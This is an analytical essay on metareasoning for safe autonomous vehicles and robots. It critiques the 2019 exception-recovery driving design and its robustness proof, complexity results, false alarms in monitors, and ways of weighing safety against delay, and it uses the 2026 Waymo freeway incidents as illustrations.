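The full set of handlers avoided nine handovers and saved 150.7 seconds, or about 16.7 seconds per handover avoided. Safely passing control to the driver and back took 8 seconds each way, which accounts for 16 of those seconds, so the handlers themselves were less than a second faster per obstacle than the driver. The autonomy column is consistent with this, since the car was out of autonomous control for about 30 seconds per handover, enough for the two transfers and 14 or 15 seconds of human driving.

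Most of the time saved therefore came from avoiding transfers, so the saving depends on how long each transfer takes. If each took 2 seconds, the same nine handovers would take only about 43 seconds. The best autonomy figure also depends on the route, since a quarter of the obstacles were designed to require human help. On a route without such obstacles, the figure would be 100% if the handlers worked as they did here.

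Adding handlers clearly reduced the need for human help, but the test provides much less evidence about the metareasoning. Every car that finished used the same kind of meta level, and none used a simpler selector, such as a rule that runs the handler for whatever the camera reports. The results also don't include how often the belief led to the wrong handler. The car with no handlers is a weak baseline because its only model contains no obstacles. Incidents were already at zero in the version that calls a person for everything, so the automated handlers did not lower the number. The table gives no error bars or number of runs.

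The researchers also drove a prototype on a real road, where it met a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. This trial shows that the design can run on a real car. The researchers call the vehicle effective but report no measurements from the trial.

More recent tests cover a wider range of hazards. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into recorded driving scenes to create 21 tasks in six groups, and measures how much clearance a planner leaves. Current planners often left too little. The 2019 table could not show this problem, because a car that passed a pedestrian with centimeters to spare would have counted as having no incident.

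### What the robustness theorem proves

Svegliato and colleagues also prove that their vehicle is "robust". A system is robust if, for any exception on its list and any state in which that exception may arise, some strong or conditionally strong handler is guaranteed to resolve it. A handler is strong if it is guaranteed to resolve its exception from every state, and conditionally strong if the guarantee covers only some states. To prove that the vehicle meets this definition, they argue that every obstacle handler is strong.

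The argument treats each handler's task as a stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which the agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, state two conditions for such a problem. First, some policy must reach the goal with probability 1 from every state. Second, any policy that might never reach the goal must have infinite expected cost. The handler model meets the second condition because a crashed car incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. For the first, the proof relies on a policy in which the car stops and waits until the obstacle no longer blocks the road.

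Waiting works when the obstacle is a pedestrian who will eventually walk on. If the obstacle clears with probability p at each step, the car waits 1/p steps on average and gets through with probability 1, as long as p is above zero. But the paper defines a static obstacle as one that stays stopped permanently. For that obstacle p is zero, so the car waits forever, which the paper counts as a dead end. A modeler could give the obstacle a tiny chance of leaving, but the guarantee would then depend on an event the definition rules out. The actual handler for static obstacles passes immediately, and the proof does not show that this is safe.

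For the proof to cover a permanently parked car, a neighboring lane would have to open eventually with probability 1, and the passing maneuver would have to be free of collisions. The proof would also have to start from the blocked position instead of covering every state, since no policy can get a crashed car to the goal. Kolobov and colleagues define a class of problems for this case, in which dead ends exist but the agent can avoid them from a known starting state.

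On a real road, passing usually carries some risk. Even if it leads to a collision only once in a million attempts, its expected cost in this model is infinite. Waiting for a car that never leaves also has infinite cost, so the model provides no way to choose between the two. Kolobov and colleagues offer two solutions. One sets a finite penalty for reaching a dead end and minimizes expected cost. The other maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties.

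These solutions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a stopped van has a 0.1% chance of leaving each second, and a collision counts as 10 million seconds of delay. Waiting takes 1,000 seconds on average and always succeeds. Passing takes its usual time plus an expected collision penalty of 10 seconds. The car would pass under the finite-penalty rule and wait under the maximum-probability rule. Neither rule gives the theorem's unconditional guarantee, but both could rank the choices a car actually has.

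Even a repaired proof would show only that a suitable handler exists for each listed exception, not that the system's belief about which exception it faces would select that handler. The theorem would still hold if the meta level mistook every motionless pedestrian for a parked car. A guarantee for the whole system would have to show that the car can tell the exceptions apart before it does anything irreversible, or that running the wrong handler is safe. In the patent application, a system can also count as robust because its list omits every exception that lacks a suitable handler. The driving model has no exception value for an unfamiliar obstacle, so if a police car deliberately blocked the lane, the system could confidently believe it was an ordinary parked car.

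A newer driving system, *AutoAgent0* (2026), relies less on naming the exception correctly. It also has a normal planner and a separate recovery process, but recovery starts when a rule-based checker accepts none of the normal planner's proposals. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then picks a type of maneuver. The system computes a path for that maneuver from the geometry of the scene, and the checker tests the path before the car moves. If the checker rejects it, the system can adjust the path or try another maneuver. Even if the model picks the wrong maneuver for a pedestrian, the car could still stop in time, as long as its sensors have detected the pedestrian and the rules require enough clearance.

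## Does monitoring its own reasoning make a system safer?

Zilberstein and his colleagues argue that metareasoning can make autonomous systems safer, not just quicker to act. Their case needs four premises:

1. Any model simple enough to plan with leaves out situations that the system will meet.
2. A meta level can notice such a situation cheaply and in time.
3. Once it notices, it has something safe to do.
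4. It will do the safe thing even when that delays the task.

The benefit of monitoring shrinks at each step that can fail. Suppose a meta level notices 90% of the situations that the system's model leaves out, has a safe response to 80% of those, and chooses that response 95% of the time. It then deals safely with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, of the situations the model leaves out. Any harm from false alarms reduces the benefit further.

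### Whether models have to leave things out

In the 2019 exception-recovery paper, Svegliato and colleagues write that designers simplify their models because fuller ones would take too long to solve and too much work to design. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar add a third reason, the limits of data collection, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). They study harmful effects that the model does not represent and that designers struggle to foresee. For example, a car whose model covers collisions but not puddles might drive through a puddle at full speed and soak a pedestrian without detecting a problem.

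Driverless cars still handle some situations on public roads badly. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, the Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly entered work zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

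These incidents illustrate the problem but do not test Zilberstein's methods. They also suggest an objection to the first premise, because engineers can foresee construction zones. Once they know about a hazard, they can add it to the model or the training data, and the improved system may not need a monitor for it. A monitor would also miss some wrong entries. If the cameras miss the cones, the sensor readings match the model's predictions for an open lane, so the monitor has no mismatch to detect.

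Better models reduce the number of surprises, but some failures arise from interactions between components that each work as designed. Molnar (2024), in *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots*, observes that even theoretically perfect path planners sometimes fail because of how they interact with perception, mapping and the choice of goals. For instance, a mapping program might mark tall grass as a wall. The planner would correctly report that no path exists, and the program that sets goals might keep sending it the same goal. A monitor that counted the failed attempts could break this loop, even though a better planner would not. Molnar's thesis develops ways to monitor for planning failures within the US Army Research Laboratory's software for ground robots.

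The premise is therefore hard to deny for a robot in unfamiliar terrain or a car on open roads. How much a monitor can add depends on how many gaps remain after engineers have improved the rest of the system.

### The cost of noticing

A meta level also uses computing time, and solving its problems exactly can be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this for three kinds of decision in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003).

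One problem is how to divide computing time among several anytime algorithms. In one example, a newspaper company has until early morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each extra hour of planning would save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all of them on the third city. The extra hour changes the entire schedule, so the company can't just extend its five-hour plan. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the problem grows.

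A system must also decide which options to examine before choosing one. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites, where it might find gold worth 5, silver worth 3 or copper worth 2. It has time for two tests and should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it has no reason to test for copper, which is worth less. Testing for gold is still useful because a positive result, though fallible, raises the expected value of digging for gold to 3.33, which is more than the silver is worth. If there is no silver, the robot should test for copper instead. This kind of problem is NP-hard even when one test is enough to determine each option's value.

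The last problem is choosing which tests to run to find out what state the world is in, when the agent can run only a few. It most resembles the problem facing a car that has to work out what is blocking its lane. In general it is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

A later result sounds more encouraging. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied an agent that chooses at each step between acting on its current plan and thinking longer while the world keeps changing, like a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Lin showed that finding the best choices is at most polynomially harder than running the planner. The proof involves running the planner to the end, recording every internal configuration it passes through, and pairing each configuration with each state of the world. This produces a larger MDP that standard methods can solve.

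The method in the proof is too slow for a rover that must act quickly. With 1,000 world states and a million planner configurations, the larger MDP would have a billion states. By the time the agent had built it, the planner would have finished, so the agent would no longer need to decide when to stop planning. Lin therefore calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical".

The two papers are consistent with each other. Lin compares the difficulty of metareasoning with the planner's running time, which may already be very long, while Conitzer and Sandholm measure it against the size of the problem's description. Lin's agent also has only one planner and one task, so it doesn't have to divide its time among several planners or tasks.

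Neither paper rules out good approximations or easy special cases. Lin's approximate method is myopic, but it performed well on problems where metareasoning could help a lot. A standard dynamic program can solve a moderate-sized newspaper problem, with ten planners and 100 time steps, in roughly 100,000 additions, which take a modern processor less than a millisecond. The problem is also solvable in polynomial time if every planner's returns diminish steadily, though Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms have a setup phase during which nothing improves.

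Most of this theory concerns how long to think and what to examine. Noticing that the model no longer fits the world can take far less computation. The meta level in the 2019 driving system had 16 states, so each belief update takes about 256 multiplications to predict the new state and 16 more to account for the latest signal. Computing the policy takes the most computation, but designers can do it before the car is driven.

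### False alarms and the monitor's own mistakes

For a small monitor like this, accuracy is a bigger problem than the computation it needs. Suppose a car checks itself once a second and meets a real exception once every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the car will have about ten false alarms for every real exception, even if the monitor catches every exception. Requiring two alarms in a row would eliminate nearly all the false ones if the errors were independent, but a camera system that misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle will probably do so again a second later.

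A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes a car brake on a freeway, and Waymo's requests for confirmation added to the congestion during the San Francisco power failure. A more sensitive monitor might have prevented some of the company's later entries into work zones, but it would also have caused more needless stops. Designers can reduce both missed hazards and needless stops only with better information, such as a second sensor or an up-to-date feed of road closures.

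The monitor can also be wrong in ways that it cannot detect. A second monitor could check the first, but it could be wrong too. Lin describes a similar regress for computing time. An agent that divides its time between planning and metareasoning needs meta-metareasoning to choose the division, and so on without end. Designers can stop this regress by giving the monitor a small, fixed amount of computing time. They can stop the regress of monitors checking monitors by making the last one simple enough to check mathematically.

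In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) use an intelligent control system for the robot's routine work and a separate safety system that oversees it through functions engineers can formally verify. They demonstrated the design on a small wheeled robot inspecting a nuclear environment. A safety function might, for example, stop the robot whenever its distance to an obstacle falls below a limit. A proof can establish that the function always does this when the sensor reports a short distance, but not that the sensor is right or that distance is the only thing that matters.

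The 2019 belief-based meta level is harder to verify because its behavior depends on estimated probabilities, but it can respond differently to a parked car and a pedestrian at the same distance. A car could also use a simple verified rule to check each maneuver the meta level selects, much as *AutoAgent0* checks its recovery paths.

### Having something safe to do

Noticing a problem helps only if the system has a good response. In 2015, Robohub described Zilberstein's work on giving a vehicle a backup plan for emergencies. The car can just stop if it is in a parking lot, but stopping may be the most dangerous choice in the fast lane of a freeway. There, the car needs a way to reach the shoulder while it still can't interpret what is ahead.

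The objection to the 2019 design is that its designers list the exceptions in advance and leave everything else to a person, who may not be ready to take over. The simulation allowed eight seconds for each transfer of control, and a car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 240 meters in that time. Unless the meta level detects the problem at least that far ahead, the car has to slow down or steer away on its own before anyone can help. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, and remote staff can face hundreds of requests at once when one event affects a whole fleet.

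The case for automated handlers is stronger, however, if people are unreliable helpers. In the 2019 simulation, the handlers cut the number of handovers from 12 to 3. If a real person took over in time on 90% of occasions, the chance of getting through all the handovers would be 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 28%, without the handlers and 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, with them. The car would gain this much only if the handlers were reliable themselves. The simulation could not show this benefit because the simulated person always succeeded.

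People can also help before an emergency. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar propose one method in which a person makes modest changes to the environment so that the agent does less harm while completing the same task. For example, someone might roll up a rug that a cleaning robot tends to damage. In another of their methods, the agent uses human feedback or its own exploration to learn a penalty for a side effect.

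Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed 183 people about a robot vacuum cleaner and an autonomous vehicle for *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021). Respondents were willing to give feedback and rearrange their surroundings, and they tolerated side effects that did not threaten safety. These answers provide little evidence about emergencies, because moving a rug at leisure is very different from taking the wheel within eight seconds.

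Zilberstein's group also works on competence-aware systems, which estimate what they can do reliably and plan accordingly. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) presents a robot that learns to predict its failures without a list of their causes. Before it enters a new place, the robot learns when its perception tends to be wrong, using patterns that do not depend on location. Once there, it learns which of these errors are likely to make its task fail, and it plans paths to avoid them. For example, if reflective floors cause errors in its depth camera, the robot could avoid a shiny corridor it has never visited, while a method that only counted failures at each location would have to fail in that corridor first.

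In simulations of several mobile robot tasks, the method did better than a baseline that relied on failure frequencies. The researchers also validated it on a real robot, among obstacles and terrain that were hard to perceive.

This answers part of the objection, because designers no longer have to name every kind of failure. But the method covers failures caused by errors in perception, and a car might see a police officer's raised hand clearly without knowing that it means stop. The robot also refines its predictions during deployment, so it presumably needs some failures to learn from. That is tolerable for a slow robot in a corridor, but repeated failures would be too dangerous for a car learning about freeway closures.

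### When safety costs time

A system that notices a danger and knows a safe response may still not choose that response. A stopping rule that maximizes utility will give up some safety to save time, which is why the small robot in the 2018 tests took a dangerous path between boxes when delay greatly reduced utility.

Zilberstein's group later designed a system that handles safety separately from the task. In *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Svegliato, Basich and colleagues (2022) observe that experts cannot guarantee safety in every scenario, however carefully they specify the main model. Their system runs one process that carries out the task and, in parallel, several safety processes that each address one specified safety concern. The safety processes make recommendations, and a conflict resolver arbitrates between them. The system tries to limit both the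 severity of the safety concerns and interference with the task.

Unlike the 2019 design, this system can address a safety concern while the task continues. It also needs arbitration, because sensible recommendations can conflict. On a planetary rover, the process monitoring wheel slip might recommend driving slowly while the process monitoring temperature recommends driving quickly into the shade.

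The safety of any such system depends on how it weighs danger against delay. The table below, an invented example, gives three choices for a rover on loose ground.

| Choice | Severity of the danger, 0–10 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving at full speed | 6 | none |
| Slow down | 3 | 10 minutes |
| Stop and wait | 1 | 60 minutes |

If a designer treats each point of severity as equivalent to 2 minutes of delay, the rover should keep driving. At 10 minutes a point it should slow down, and at 30 it should stop. A weighted sum like this can still produce a dangerous choice if the weight on danger is low enough. Separate safety processes at least make the weight explicit, so engineers and regulators can argue about it.

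The designer could also rank the objectives, so that the rover minimizes danger first and considers delay only to break ties. It would then always stop and wait. If the designer allowed a slack of two points, the rover would pick the quickest choice with a severity of 3 or less, which is to slow down.

In their work on side effects, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar rank the task above avoiding harm. The agent may give up a limited amount of task performance, called the slack, to reduce harm. If the quickest route takes 100 seconds and the slack is 10%, the agent picks the least harmful route that takes at most 110 seconds, even if a 115-second route would do no harm. The order of the objectives matters as much as the slack. Putting the task first is reasonable when the car might splash pedestrians, but not when it might hit them.

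A robot that puts safety first may never move, because staying still may carry the lowest risk of collision. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) identifies conditions under which a problem with ranked costs has an optimal policy that is certain to reach the goal. It also gives a search algorithm that finds optimal policies while skipping a large part of the state space, so planning with ranked costs doesn't have to be impractically slow.

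A designer can also make safety a constraint, which rules out some actions no matter how much time they would save. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) use a similar structure for ethics in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. Their system optimizes its task while following an ethical framework, such as a set of duties. They tested it in driving simulations and in a user study with planning and robotics experts.

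These methods answer the objection that a meta level will trade safety for time, as long as the designers choose the right weights, rankings or constraints. Someone still has to specify what counts as dangerous. Svegliato, Basich and colleagues found their 2022 system effective in a simulation of planetary rover exploration. A simulation contains only the dangers its designers thought of, so it is a weak test of how the system would handle unforeseen ones, unless the designers deliberately leave some simulated dangers out of the safety processes.

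The best defense of the 2022 design is that a list of concerns can cover more than a list of situations. A process that monitors for overheating can detect it whether the cause is the sun, a jammed wheel or a failed fan, and a rule about clearance applies to a fallen tree as well as a parked car. But some dangers can't be measured so simply. A closed freeway lane may be smooth, dry and empty for half a mile before the first worker appears, so a car that monitored only its clearance would rate that lane as safer than the crowded one next to it.
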